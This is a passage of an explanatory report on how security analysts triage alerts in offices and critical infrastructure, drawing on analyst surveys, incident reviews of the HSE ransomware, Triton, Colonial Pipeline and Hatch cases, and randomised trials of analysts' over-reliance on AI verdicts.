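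Evidence is hardest to get from the equipment closest to the physical harm. All 32 respondents rated network traffic as highly valuable, while only 16% said the same of data from controllers and other field devices. The low rating may reflect how hard this data is to obtain as much as how informative it is, since 75% said it takes a lot of effort to collect and 97% said it disappears quickly. In the second survey, of 20 industrial security professionals, one respondent said that devices at Levels 0 and 1 have no meaningful security logs and don't record basics such as the source address of a connection. Another said that staff need the vendor's approval to log in to vendor-owned equipment or install security tools on it.

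In the second survey, 18 of the 20 respondents also said that people need to validate automated alerts by hand, and 12 said that human analysts detect anomalies better than automated systems. These are practitioners' opinions of their own profession, and Asiri and colleagues did not test them. Respondents also acknowledged the limits of SOC staff. One said that an IT security team may take a changed pump setpoint or controller timer for a routine adjustment, when an OT engineer would recognise it as possible manipulation.

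### What SOC analysts say they do

Alahmadi and colleagues (2022) surveyed 20 SOC practitioners online and interviewed 21, most for about an hour. The interviewees worked in seven SOCs, mainly in Britain, five of which monitored other organisations' networks for a fee. Only two of the 20 survey respondents used tools based on machine learning, so the findings mostly concern alerts from older, rule-based tools. The sample is small, as is normal in this field. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), which draws on 25 interviews of its own, compares earlier studies of practitioners and AI tools, and the largest sample it lists is Alahmadi's 21.

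The "99% false positives" in the title of Alahmadi's paper comes from one lead analyst, who added that the team still has to look at every alert. The analyst was expressing frustration, not reporting a measured rate. Survey respondents' estimates varied. One said that 1 in 100 of the alerts they investigated was a real threat, and another said that 50 in 200 were legitimate. Of the 20 respondents, 14 agreed that their tools often produce false positives, and two disagreed.

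Yet the same respondents were evenly split on whether intrusion detection systems detect attacks adequately. In the interviews, practitioners distinguished benign triggers, such as the supercomputing centre's own scans, from false alarms, in which no security-related event took place, which may explain the split. One interviewee's tools raised many alerts about vulnerable versions of Java. The alerts were accurate, but the customers had many old versions and meant to keep them. Because most of the 99% are benign triggers, Alahmadi and colleagues consider a high false-positive rate a poor measure of a tool's technical quality.

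Reducing false alarms requires a better detector, while handling benign triggers requires more information about the site. Some alerts fit neither category neatly. One company sold a piece of furniture called a drop table, and every sale set off an alert for a database attack because "drop table" is also a command that deletes data. The rule had matched the right text, but nothing relevant to security had happened. The analysts could not switch the rule off because it might catch a real attack.

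Both kinds take time to check, and Alahmadi and colleagues warn that the tedium can cause "alarm burnout" and eventually lead analysts to stop responding. A chemical dosing alert that maintenance sets off every week could have the same effect, however accurate the detector is.

### The cues they describe

Knowledge of the local network came up most often. In the survey, 58% said they process alerts according to what they know of normal activity, compared with 47% who go by the tool's severity rating. Interviewees gave examples of why this knowledge matters. One team investigated a large volume of unfamiliar network traffic before learning that colleagues had installed a new security tool without telling them or the networking team at the next desks. Another team spent time on heavy traffic from a customer to an outside company before discovering that the customer had just bought that company.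 An analyst who didn't know that a customer's offices closed on Fridays could mistake the lack of activity for a failure.

Analysts also want to know what the machine involved does, where it sits and who owns it. An attack on Linux is of little interest if the target runs Windows. In an industrial network, an alert about the workstation that programs the controllers deserves attention because of what that machine does. But analysts cannot always get this information. Some customers share few logs, and one interviewee said security classifications can keep analysts from ever seeing a customer's network diagrams.

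Analysts also judge an alert by the record of the tool that raised it. They start with alerts from tools they consider reliable, and they have more respect for rules they wrote themselves to combine several sources. One incident responder reported being unable to respect alerts from a product that does not disclose why they fired. Allocating attention this way is reasonable, but a tool that is usually wrong may be the only one that detects a particular attack.

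The same weak evidence could lead one analyst to close an alert and another to escalate it, because their incentives differ. Some SOCs judge analysts by how many tickets they close, which rewards quick dismissal. Analysts at SOCs that serve paying customers can face the opposite pressure, because failing to report an attack may make them look incompetent or expose the company to a fine. One engineer said that most analysts are afraid not to raise an alert with the customer.

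All of this is self-reported. Analysts who say that local knowledge guides their decisions may be describing good practice, or how they remember the cases that went well.

### What analysts did with real alerts

For *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026), Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese observed 12 full-time analysts at a SOC in the German-speaking region of Europe. In April 2025, the analysts reviewed six real cases from the SOC's own records, which together contained 24 alerts and more than 30,000 logged events. Using their normal tools, including a database of the company's machines, they judged whether each case was a real threat and wrote down why. They had 30 minutes for all six cases, or about five minutes a case, half the median in an earlier exercise in which four analysts thought aloud as they worked.

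The analysts made the right decision in 60 of 72 instances, or 83%. They gave a correct explanation for only 22 of those 60. The explanation was wrong or too vague in 35 others and missing in three.

| Case | Real threat? | Right decisions (of 12) | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan by the company's own vulnerability scanner | No | 12 | 8 |
| Developers' traffic that a firewall rule allowed | No | 11 | 1 |
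| Blocked contact with an attacker's server | Yes | 9 | 5 |
| Windows connectivity checks | No | 9 | 2 |
| Repeated transmissions on unstable Wi-Fi | No | 9 | 3 |
| Malicious script, already quarantined | Yes | 10 | 4 |

(The paper's counts for each case add up to 23 correct explanations, one more than its overall total.)

Four of the six cases were false positives, so an analyst who called everything harmless would have scored 67%. This makes the 83% less impressive than it looks. Moosmann and colleagues also list the Windows connectivity checks as a false positive but call them a true alarm in a footnote, explaining that the machine should never have produced that traffic. If the footnote is correct, the nine analysts who dismissed the alert were wrong.

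The developers' traffic is the most revealing case. To judge it properly, analysts had to know how the company worked, and Alahmadi's interviewees said they relied on that kind of knowledge. Eleven analysts got the answer right but only one explained it adequately, and some confirmed that they had gone by what felt normal. Experienced people can recognise a pattern without being able to describe it, so a poor explanation doesn't prove that the decision was a guess. Moosmann and colleagues acknowledge that some analysts may have known the reason and written it down badly. The marking was also strict. Three reviewers looked for explanations that showed understanding or would help another analyst, and they rejected any that came with a wrong decision.

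The quality of the analysts' explanations was more closely related to the checks they made than to their experience or confidence. The three analysts who gave the best explanations compared several log fields, checked them against the database of machines and looked for related events. One of the weakest finished in 18 minutes, expressed high confidence and did not look at the detailed fields; one explanation was only that the action "was prevented, it is OK". A participant with more than ten years in IT also gave some of the poorest reasoning. The study had only 12 participants, so these observations about individuals should not be used to predict how well other analysts will do.

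The exercise also shows why self-reports need checking, because participants often blamed missing information when nearly everything they asked for was in the logs or the database. They had failed to find or understand it in the time available. A tool that shows the machine's role, owner and recent changes beside the alert might help more than additional data would. The analysts used no AI during the exercise, because the SOC had no AI system in operation and the researchers did not allow any. Beforehand, five said they used AI but felt unsafe doing so, and seven said they did not use it.

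The SOC monitors industrial controllers as well as office systems, but none of the six cases concerned a physical process. The analysts also worked alone and could not ask a colleague or phone the plant. An analyst's inability to explain a decision is a greater problem when someone else has to act on it. In the case of suspected contact with an attacker's server, some analysts gave only the name of the alert, "Suspected Botnet", as their explanation, which would leave a control-room operator with nothing to check against the plant.

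## What has happened when a warning was misread or a protective action was wrong?

The analysts in that exercise could be wrong without hurting anyone. At an Irish health service, a Saudi petrochemical plant, a US fuel pipeline and a US nuclear plant, people or machines responded to warnings that were not fully understood, and the disruption lasted from two days to more than four months. As far as public accounts show, AI made none of the decisions. The cases still matter because an AI tool would send alerts to the same kinds of people, and its automatic responses would affect the same kinds of equipment.

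### The Irish health service, 2021

On 14 May 2021, criminals used ransomware called Conti to attack the Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs Ireland's public health services. Ransomware encrypts an organisation's files so that the attackers can demand money for the key. The HSE's board commissioned an independent review, PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), which draws on 81 interviews and more than 2,500 documents and other records.

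The intruder got in on 18 March, when a staff member opened a malicious spreadsheet attached to an email. Antivirus software first detected the intrusion more than six weeks before the ransomware ran. It found Cobalt Strike, which gives an intruder remote control of a machine, and Mimikatz, which steals passwords.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March | Antivirus software detects both tools on one workstation | The software, set only to monitor, does not block them, and nobody investigates |
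| 7 May | It detects Cobalt Strike on six servers | HSE staff do not notice until 12 May |
| 10 May | A hospital's antivirus software detects Cobalt Strike on two machines | The hospital's security provider says the risk is low because the software has dealt with it |
| 12 May | The HSE's own security provider emails about two servers | Staff run the scans that the provider asked for |
| 12 May, evening | A second hospital, "Hospital A", reports a break-in that seems to come from the HSE | The HSE investigates the next day and blames the hospital |
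| 13 May | The provider reports unhandled threats on at least 16 machines | The security team asks colleagues to restart servers |

All of these warnings were correct, but the people who received them were poorly equipped to assess them. The HSE had about 70,000 devices and 15 full-time posts in its cybersecurity teams, filled mostly by people with a general IT background. It had no SOC, no plan for responding to a cyberattack, and nobody watching the antivirus alerts around the clock. PwC concludes that staff lacked the expertise to see how serious the detections were. They also did not connect the hospital's report with their own provider's emails. They traced the suspicious addresses to two HSE servers but still decided the hospital was the source of the threat. The reassurance on 10 May was also wrong, because the first hospital's software had failed to quarantine the files.

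Nobody can say how hard these alerts were to pick out, because nobody can count the harmless alerts that surrounded them. The ransomware encrypted the server that collected the antivirus alerts, and the HSE never recovered it.

The ransomware ran at about one in the morning. On a call that began at 5:10, staff decided to disconnect the national health network, and the HSE then switched off all its systems. That morning 31 of the 54 acute hospitals cancelled at least some services, though emergency care continued. Some hospitals lost access to radiotherapy plans and could not safely continue treating cancer patients without new scans. One surgeon phoned a family doctor to ask where a patient was, although the patient had already had the operation. The attackers released a decryption key on 20 May, but recovery still took more than four months. PwC found too little data to measure the harm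 to patients, partly because of the backlog of paper records and partly because the pandemic was also disrupting care.

The shutdown cut off the attacker, but it had costs of its own, because the order applied to every hospital whatever its condition. One hospital had an outside firm check its systems, got them back and resumed urgent radiotherapy within a week. (PwC says that the firm found this hospital unaffected, but also lists it among those where the ransomware ran.)

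Two organisations acted on similar warnings in time. Hospital A called in incident responders on 12 May, reset the passwords of 4,500 accounts and changed its firewall settings. Ireland's Department of Health, alerted by its own provider on 13 May, installed a tool that detects and blocks malicious behaviour on individual machines, and the tool stopped the ransomware on most of the department's systems. PwC thinks that a similar response would probably have prevented the widespread encryption at the HSE. That seems plausible, although both organisations had far smaller networks. The HSE had enough alerts but lacked someone who knew that Cobalt Strike on several servers often comes before ransomware, and who had the authority to act that day.

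### The Triton attack, 2017

The warning was less obvious at Petro Rabigh, a refining and petrochemical complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. In June 2017 a safety controller shut down part of the complex, and nobody could see why. Everything else seemed to be working normally. E&E News compares these controllers to circuit breakers because they stop a process without waiting for a person to agree.

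The shutdown came on a Saturday evening, when few engineers were on site, according to Julian Gutmanis, who helped investigate the later attack. But Idaho National Laboratory's *Triton Malware Attack Against Petro Rabigh* (2022) dates it to 2 June, which was a Friday. The people on duty knew that a controller had tripped and that the process looked healthy, but not that intruders had already reached an engineering workstation and were putting malware, later named Triton, on the safety controllers.

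Accounts of what they did next conflict. In Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019), Gutmanis says that the controllers' manufacturer, Schneider Electric, collected logs, checked the hardware and fixed what it took to be a mechanical problem. Schneider says that it was not on site, and that the plant removed the main processors and sent them to a laboratory in California, where engineers found no fault. It adds that the laboratory could not have identified a cyberattack because cutting the power had already cleared the memory. In both accounts, nobody found the malware. CyberScoop's *Trisis investigator says Saudi plant outage could have been prevented* (2019) reports that the June investigation covered mechanics and engineering but not cybersecurity.

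The plant restarted after about a week, and the intruders remained undetected for two more months. On the evening of 4 August, six infected controllers began a safety shutdown. Control-room engineers again saw nothing unusual on their screens or on the plant floor. This time the company widened its search, and investigators found the malware.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* describes an indictment that explains both shutdowns. Prosecutors allege that the attackers designed Triton to stop the safety systems from working while they appeared normal, but that it caused a fault that triggered those systems. No court has tested the allegation. If it is right, the process was not in danger at the time of either shutdown, but there was good reason to shut the plant down because Triton had tampered with its last line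 of defence. Gutmanis said the worst case was a release of toxic hydrogen sulphide.

Nobody was hurt. Idaho National Laboratory says the August outage lasted ten days and cost about $938,000 in lost revenue. That amount is hard to believe for an outage of the whole complex, because it is less than an hour of the company's sales, which E&E News puts at more than $9 billion a year.

Better evidence was available in June. A copy of the controller's memory, taken before anyone cut the power, might have contained the malware. The company's antivirus software had also flagged Mimikatz at some point, and there were remote sessions from the office network to engineering workstations. An engineer who examined only the controller might reasonably suspect a hardware fault, and a security analyst who saw only the Mimikatz alert might take it for a routine infection. Someone who saw both would have had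 strong grounds to suspect an attack on the plant. Idaho National Laboratory counts 41 observable signs that preceded the August shutdown, 14 of them relatively easy to notice. It estimates that spotting them sooner could have cut the time needed to understand the attack to less than ten days. The laboratory made that estimate in hindsight, knowing which signs to look for.

If Schneider's account is right, the finding of "no fault" was a clue because it ruled out one explanation for the shutdown without providing another, but the plant restarted anyway.

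### Colonial Pipeline, 2021

A week before the attack on the HSE, Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast, made the opposite choice. Its chief executive, Joseph Blount, described the decision to a US Senate committee that June. Shortly before five in the morning on 7 May, an employee found a ransom note on a computer in the office network. The note made it clear that an attack was under way, but not how far the attackers had got.

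Staff did not know whether the ransomware had reached the OT that runs the pipeline. The employee told a control-centre supervisor, who ordered a halt. By 6:10 the company had stopped all 5,500 miles of pipeline. Blount said the company wanted to contain the attack and keep it out of the OT, if it was not there already. People briefed on the matter gave CNN another reason: the attack had disabled the billing system, and Colonial could not be sure of charging customers correctly.

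Colonial began restarting the pipeline on 12 May, five days after shutting it down. By then drivers were panic-buying and thousands of filling stations had run out of fuel. The company had paid a ransom of about $4.4 million, much of which the US government later recovered. Investigators found no evidence that the attackers had reached the operational technology (OT).

That finding does not show that the shutdown was a mistake. The supervisor had about an hour and no way to rule out that the OT was compromised, and a halted pipeline is much safer than one under an attacker's control. Whether to stop depended on the probability of that compromise, which is the *p* in the cost threshold.

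Independent monitoring of the OT could have narrowed that uncertainty, but only if it was good at catching intruders. Suppose, with invented figures, that there was a 20% chance that the attackers had reached the OT, and that a detector there had raised no alert. If the detector catches 90% of such intrusions and raises no false alerts, the absence of an alert cuts the chance to about 2%. If it catches only half, the chance is still 11%, above the 9.1% threshold in the earlier plant example. A company that has never measured its detector's recall therefore cannot tell how much the absence of an alert should reassure it.

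Preparation would also have helped. In 2022 the US pipeline safety regulator proposed fining Colonial nearly $1 million. It alleged, among other things, that the company had not planned properly for shutting down and restarting the pipeline by hand, and that this had made the disruption worse.

### The Hatch nuclear plant, 2008

A software update, not an attack, led to the shutdown of Unit 2 at the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia on 7 March 2008. Brian Krebs reported the case in the *Washington Post* that June, using information from the plant's owner, Southern Company. An engineer had updated the software on a business-network computer that collected chemical and diagnostic data from one of the plant's main control systems. The update was meant to keep the data on the two systems the same, but when the computer restarted, it reset the data on the control system. The safety systems treated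 the missing data as a drop in the water that cools the reactor's fuel, and shut down the unit.

Technicians knew that the two networks could exchange data in both directions. But the engineer who installed the update did not know that the software synchronised them, or that restarting an office computer would reset a control system. The shutdown was automatic and involved no human decision.

The unit stayed offline for about 48 hours. The company said the safety systems had worked as designed and nobody had been in danger. Engineers then physically disconnected the affected servers from each other.

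The safety systems were probably right to treat a loss of data about cooling water as dangerous, since otherwise the reactor would run without anyone knowing whether its fuel was covered. It would have been better to stop the error before it reached them. A diagram of what the update could write to, or a trial restart on a test system, might have revealed the connection. A separate signal for "no reading" would at least have shown the operators that the fault was in the data.

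### Where AI comes in

There seems to be no publicly documented case from 2025 or 2026 of an AI security tool's verdict or response disrupting an infrastructure service. The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 was similar, but a faulty update to security software caused it, not a wrong judgement about an attack.

The lack of cases is only weak evidence that AI tools are safe. Infrastructure companies seldom publish accounts of their mistakes, and Gutmanis still would not name the Saudi plant in public more than a year after the attack. A wrong automatic response may also be hard to recognise. If software blocked a legitimate connection to a controller, operators would probably see a communications failure and call the network team, much as Petro Rabigh's staff looked for a broken part.

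A run of outages in November 2026 led many people to suspect AI. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, lists failures at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, among others. The most serious for infrastructure was a fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network on 13 November, which stopped departures nationwide for more than four hours. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage.

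The NSA's outage is the only one that an official linked to AI, and the link is indirect. AI had helped to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and organisations were rushing to fix them. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems, including the NSA's, had failed to come back up after this patching. The agency said only that the network had gone down during scheduled routine maintenance. If Clayton is right, the AI's warning was correct but the patching caused the outage. Such outages could become more common as AI finds flaws faster than companies can test the fixes. Testing is especially slow in OT, where a restart may mean stopping a physical process.

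A more accurate AI detector would have made little difference at the HSE, where the existing software was right. Software that joined related alerts might have connected the hospital's report with the antivirus detections. But a language model could also have written a fluent summary that blamed the hospital, and staff with so little expertise would have struggled to spot the error. Automatic blocking would have had a better chance of stopping the attack, but Hatch illustrates the risk of giving software the power to act on its own in a plant. A learned model can also mistake missing data for a real change in the process.

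### Comparing the two errors

Staff at the HSE and Petro Rabigh failed to act on true warnings, while Hatch's safety systems acted on a false one. At Colonial, the warning about the office network was true, but the threat to its OT was only a possibility.

| Case | Error | Disruption |
|---|---|---|
| HSE | Inaction on true warnings | More than four months to restore systems |
| Petro Rabigh | An attack taken for a technical fault | About a week in June, then ten days in August |
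| Colonial | Possibly none; a shutdown with no sign of OT compromise | Five days until restart began |
| Hatch | Automatic shutdown on false data | About two days |

Disruption lasted longer in the cases where people failed to act, but four cases are not enough to show that this is generally true. These cases became well known because they went badly. Organisations rarely publish reviews of the thousands of alerts that analysts rightly closed, or of a needless disconnection that stopped a plant for an hour. The organisations also differ too much for a direct comparison, since a health service has far more computers to restore than a single reactor does.

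The two errors differ more clearly in who controls the damage. A company that shuts down needlessly can start repairing its mistake as soon as it understands it, though restarting may take days. If it misses an attack, the intruder decides what happens next. The HSE's attackers chose when to run the ransomware and when to release the decryption key. At Petro Rabigh, the safety systems tripped because of a flaw in the malware. Without that flaw, the intruders could have waited for a moment when a disabled safety system would do the most harm.

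People also discover some errors sooner than others. They quickly notice when a pipeline stops, and managers will ask who ordered it. At Petro Rabigh, the wrong diagnosis looked like a successful repair for two months. A company that learns only from the mistakes it can see will therefore tend to become too reluctant to act, and a classifier trained on its analysts' past decisions could reproduce this tendency.

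Failing to act early can also make a larger, more harmful action necessary later. On 12 May, Hospital A could still protect itself by resetting passwords and changing its firewall. By the morning of 14 May, the HSE was switching off the national health service's computers, including those in hospitals the ransomware had not reached.

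## Do analysts notice when the AI is wrong?

The HSE's staff wrongly blamed Hospital A for the break-in. If an AI tool had made the same mistake, someone would have had to notice it. The best evidence on whether security analysts notice such mistakes comes from a randomised trial with phishing emails. Analysts who saw the AI's verdict were much more likely to miss an attack that the AI had called harmless.

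### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, as when an analyst isolates a healthy workstation because the software flagged it as compromised. They make errors of omission when they miss a problem that the software did not flag. At the water utility, an analyst who reads only flagged events would miss the chlorine command if the detector scored it as normal. Accepting an explicit but wrong verdict of "harmless" has features of both errors, because the analyst follows wrong advice and misses an attack.

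*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) is the standard account. It reviews studies of automation bias and of complacency, in which people monitor an automated system too little, and concludes that attention plays a central role in both. Complacency appears when people are handling several tasks and the manual ones compete for their attention, which is normal in a control room or a SOC. Experts were affected as well as novices. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias, so telling analysts to double-check the AI will probably not help much.

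Some groups are more prone to automation bias than others. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US military academy at West Point with members of the public on an identification task with AI advice. When the task was easy and the advice wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. Participants' background in AI did not predict whether they followed it. Cadets differ from the public in many ways, so the comparison cannot show that military training caused the gap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are, all of which a company can change.

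The opposite error is disuse, which often follows a run of false alerts. *Cry Wolf* (2020), which describes a platform for experiments on analysts, cites research showing that people perform worse when real events are rare and false alarms are common. According to Ndichu and colleagues, analysts faced with many false alerts suppress whole categories of alert, skim the rest by severity and rely too heavily on the tools' severity scores. The same analyst can therefore make both errors, ignoring most alerts because so many are false but trusting the tool's severity scores when choosing which to read.

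### The Microsoft phishing trial

Bono (2025), who works for Microsoft, tested one of the company's products in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*. The product judges emails that employees have reported as suspicious. In the test, 167 security analysts from outside Microsoft each judged 25 emails as malicious or harmless and could not go back to change an answer. For each email, they had a folder containing screenshots, the message's text, a list of its links, images of the linked pages and safe copies of any attachments.

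Bono randomly assigned the analysts to three groups. The 52 in the control group saw the emails in random order and were told nothing about AI. The 56 in the "Aware" group saw the AI-flagged emails first, along with the AI's verdict on every email and a short written reason. The 59 in the "Blind" group saw the emails in the same order as the Aware group but did not know that an AI had chosen it.

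The emails came from a random sample of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, 11 of them malicious. The AI had judged all 93 correctly, so Bono simulated mistakes by reversing some verdicts and attaching a plausible reason taken from a similar email. Each analyst's queue contained 23 emails with correct verdicts (four malicious and 19 harmless) and two with reversed verdicts (one malicious and one harmless).

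Bono told the Aware group that the AI was correct in about 80% of its "malicious" verdicts and about 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts. These figures matched the queue exactly, where four out of five "malicious" verdicts and 19 out of 20 "not malicious" verdicts were correct. The analysts therefore had an accurate idea of how often the AI was wrong, but no information about which verdicts were wrong.

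The pay rules rewarded both accuracy and speed. Analysts earned four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless email. Bono then multiplied each person's percentile for accuracy by their percentile for speed and ranked the results. The top tenth received $85, the next tenth $70 and the tenth after that $55. Everyone else who made an honest effort received $35.

Under these rules, relying on the AI was a reasonable way to score well, even though it led people to miss attacks. An analyst who accepted every verdict without reading it would have earned 35 of the 40 possible points in very little time, unless Bono's checks for bad-faith entries caught it. The error rates Bono reports imply average scores of about 33 points in the Aware group and 29 in the control group.

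### How the verdicts changed people's judgement

The table gives the share of emails that analysts judged wrongly.

| Email | AI's verdict | Errors in the Aware group | Errors in the control group | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Harmless (seeded error) | 46% | 17% | Yes |
| Harmless | Malicious (seeded error) | 54% | 48% | No |
| Harmless | Harmless | 14% | 35% | Yes |
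| Malicious | Malicious | 12% | 18% | No |

When the AI judged an email harmless, the share of analysts who called it harmless rose by 21 percentage points if it really was harmless and by 29 points if it was an attack. If analysts had been good at noticing the AI's mistakes, the increase would have been much smaller for the attack. The AI's verdict seems to have made analysts more willing to call any email harmless, without making them better at telling which ones were. Even so, just over half of the Aware group overruled the AI on the attack it had missed.

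Each analyst saw only one seeded error of each kind, so 46% and 17% correspond to roughly 26 of 56 people and 9 of 52. By a rough calculation from the group sizes, the true difference is between 12 and 46 percentage points, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain.

Bono concludes that analysts did not rubber-stamp the AI's "malicious" verdicts, but the evidence for this is weaker. By the same rough calculation, the wrong "malicious" verdicts could have lowered the error rate by 13 points or raised it by 25. More reassuringly, the Aware group spent longer on malicious emails, about 2.8 minutes each against 1.9 in the control group. (The paper labels these times as seconds, but they match its totals only if they are minutes.) However, the Aware group saw most of these emails at the start of the queue, when the analysts were fresh.

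The order of the emails also complicates the main result. The Aware group saw the missed attack only after the five flagged emails, somewhere in a long run of harmless ones, while the control group could see it at any point. Fading vigilance may therefore explain some of the 29-point difference. The Blind group saw the emails in the same order as the Aware group but without the verdicts, so its miss rate would separate the effect of the order from the effect of the verdicts, but Bono does not report it.

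### The productivity gains

Bono calculated that analysts with the AI found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group. The calculation assumes the product's existing workflow, in which analysts review only the emails that the AI flags and the software closes the rest.

That figure assumes the AI makes no mistakes, as in the sample of 93. But an AI with 80% recall would still have about a 9% chance of catching all 11 malicious emails in that sample, and Bono says Microsoft measured both precision and recall at close to 80% on larger samples. At that accuracy, the gain is about fivefold, or threefold if a fifth of the emails are malicious. In all these scenarios, more than three-quarters of the gain comes from not reading the emails that the AI labels harmless, and the rest comes from seeing its verdicts and reasons.

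At 80% accuracy, the AI raised precision from 42% to 88%, so analysts wrongly flagged far fewer emails. Average recall was 70%, compared with 79% in the control group. After adjusting for experience, Bono estimates that recall fell by 4 points, which is not statistically significant, and concludes that the productivity gains did not reduce protection. The trial is too small to support that conclusion. Bono's example of an acceptable change in recall was 3 points either way, and the estimated loss is larger than that.

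### Should people review what the AI calls harmless?

The trial's own figures show a larger benefit from showing analysts the emails that the AI calls harmless than Bono suggests. Bono also argues that this has little benefit, because analysts tend to agree with the AI anyway. If employees report 1,000 emails, 120 of them malicious, and the AI has 80% recall and 80% precision, it flags 96 of the malicious emails and 24 harmless ones. The other 880, which it calls harmless, include 24 attacks. The table applies the error rates and times from the trial to those 880 emails.

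| | Nobody reviews them | Reviewers see the AI's verdict | Reviewers do not see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks found, out of 24 | 0 | About 13 | About 20 |
| Harmless emails wrongly flagged, out of 856 | 0 | About 120 | About 300 |
| Time spent | None | About 26 hours | About 35 hours |

Reviewers who see the AI's verdict miss many attacks, but they find more than half of those that would otherwise get through. For each attack they find, they spend about two hours and raise nine false flags. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the loss it prevents. Most phishing emails do little damage, but the attack on the HSE began with a malicious attachment, so an infrastructure company could reasonably decide that the two hours are worth spending.

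Analysts find about seven more attacks when the AI's verdict is hidden, but they take nine more hours and raise 180 more false alarms. A compromise is to have analysts record their own judgement before they see the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of how language models use security tools, cites research showing that this reduces over-reliance in people. Recording a judgement first can also make them disregard good advice.

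The catch rates in the table are probably too high. Bono made the seeded errors from emails that the AI had judged correctly. The attacks it actually misses are likely to be harder for people to recognise too. The case for review also weakens as the AI improves. With 99% recall it would miss only about one attack in the 1,000 emails, and few companies would spend 26 hours looking for it. But a company that closes these emails automatically cannot tell whether recall is 80% or 99% unless someone checks at least some of them.

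The result applies fairly directly to infrastructure companies' office networks, where attackers often get in through phishing, but it is harder to extend to alerts about a physical process. Bono's analysts had all the evidence for each email in one folder, while an analyst with a chlorine alert may have to phone the control room and wait for a water sample. *Trusting the Tool* also cites a review of medical decision aids, which found that the effort people put into checking advice affects how often they follow it when it is wrong. If checking an industrial alert takes more effort, analysts may check less and accept more wrong verdicts. Nobody seems to have run a comparable trial with control-room operators.

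### The Dropzone trial

A second randomised trial found large benefits but did not test whether people notice the AI's mistakes. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry association, assigned 148 people with varying experience of SOC work to investigate two simulated alerts, either with an AI agent from Dropzone AI or by hand with standard tools from Amazon and Microsoft. One alert concerned unauthorised access to files stored with Amazon's cloud service, and the other concerned failed logins that suggested someone was trying stolen passwords.

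Dropzone AI's *What 148 SOC Analysts Actually Think About AI SOC Agents* reports that analysts took an average of 58 minutes on the first alert with the agent and 105 without it. On the second alert, they took 30 minutes with it and 78 without. The agent also seems to have helped analysts stay thorough, as completeness scores fell by 16% between the two alerts in the group with the agent and by 29% in the other.

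Published accounts give the same accuracy for the group with the agent, 97% and 85% on the two alerts, but different figures for the manual group. Dropzone AI, the vendor, gives 68% and 63%, while Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* gives 86% and 81%. The agent's advantage is therefore either 29 and 22 percentage points or 11 and 4. The Cloud Security Alliance reports gains of 22% and 29%, which match the vendor's figures only if they are percentage points and the alerts are listed in reverse order.

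To detect over-reliance, researchers need cases in which the AI is wrong, and none of the published accounts of the trial mentions any. Virtualization Review's account treats both groups' confidence ratings of 3.6 to 3.7 out of 4 as a sign that analysts did not over-rely on the agent, but people can be just as confident when they copy an answer as when they work it out. The trial also offers no evidence about attacks that the AI dismisses, because it used only escalated alerts, where a person has to confirm a malicious finding.

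In the Cloud Security Alliance's summary of the report, *Beyond the Hype* (2025), 94% of participants viewed AI more positively after using the agent. This is to be expected after two cases in which the agent worked well, and it doesn't show that their trust was calibrated. The sample behind this figure may also be small. Dropzone AI reports on its page that 94% became more positive, 88% called the agent helpful, 82% called it time-saving, 12% found it confusing and 6% found it overwhelming. These percentages all match fractions of 17, so perhaps only 17 people, or a small multiple of that, answered these questions.

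Dropzone AI says it commissioned the study. The Cloud Security Alliance describes the company as a corporate member that supported the project but had no influence on its content.

### What practitioners say about over-reliance

People who work in SOCs share the concern that the Microsoft trial raises. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, by Thurner, Jost and colleagues, reports interviews with 25 practitioners from 17 organisations, held between January 2025 and April 2026. Each practitioner was asked to rate five risks of using language models: hallucination (invented facts), bias, drift, data leakage and over-reliance. Over-reliance received the highest rating in almost every interview, mainly because it could let a real attack through. "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks," said one security chief, describing how SOCs' worries have changed.

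Interviewees mostly blamed over-reliance on people and working conditions, including inexperience, time pressure and exhaustion. They also mentioned that a language model can give a coherent argument for a wrong answer. Some thought analysts feel less responsible when they share a decision with a machine. One SOC manager predicted that an analyst might skip a review because the tool works well, then skip another, until the model is making more of the decisions and nobody has noticed. A few interviewees admitted that they themselves did not always check a model's output.

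The remedies that interviewees proposed have problems. Most wanted an experienced person to verify the model's output, and some said that only experts can reliably spot its errors, but others thought the model helps junior staff most. A majority wanted models to lean towards false positives and leave the final decision to people. When real threats are rare, that could add so many false alerts that analysts begin to ignore the model. Almost all suggested connecting the model to a store of relevant documents to reduce invented answers, but only one reported doing so.

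These are opinions, and the researchers had presented over-reliance to interviewees as a risk before asking them to rate it. Most interviewees came from western Europe, and people interested in language models were probably more likely to volunteer. The interviews cannot show how often analysts accept wrong answers, but the Microsoft trial independently supports the fear of missed attacks.

### What analysts ask a language model

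Records of real work suggest that analysts seldom ask a language model for a verdict. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire sent to OpenAI's GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. About 31% asked for help with computer commands, typically what a command does. Another 22% were about writing or editing text, and 11% were about code. Only about 4% asked for a judgement, such as whether something was malicious. Singh and colleagues infer that analysts want evidence and context, and prefer to decide for themselves.

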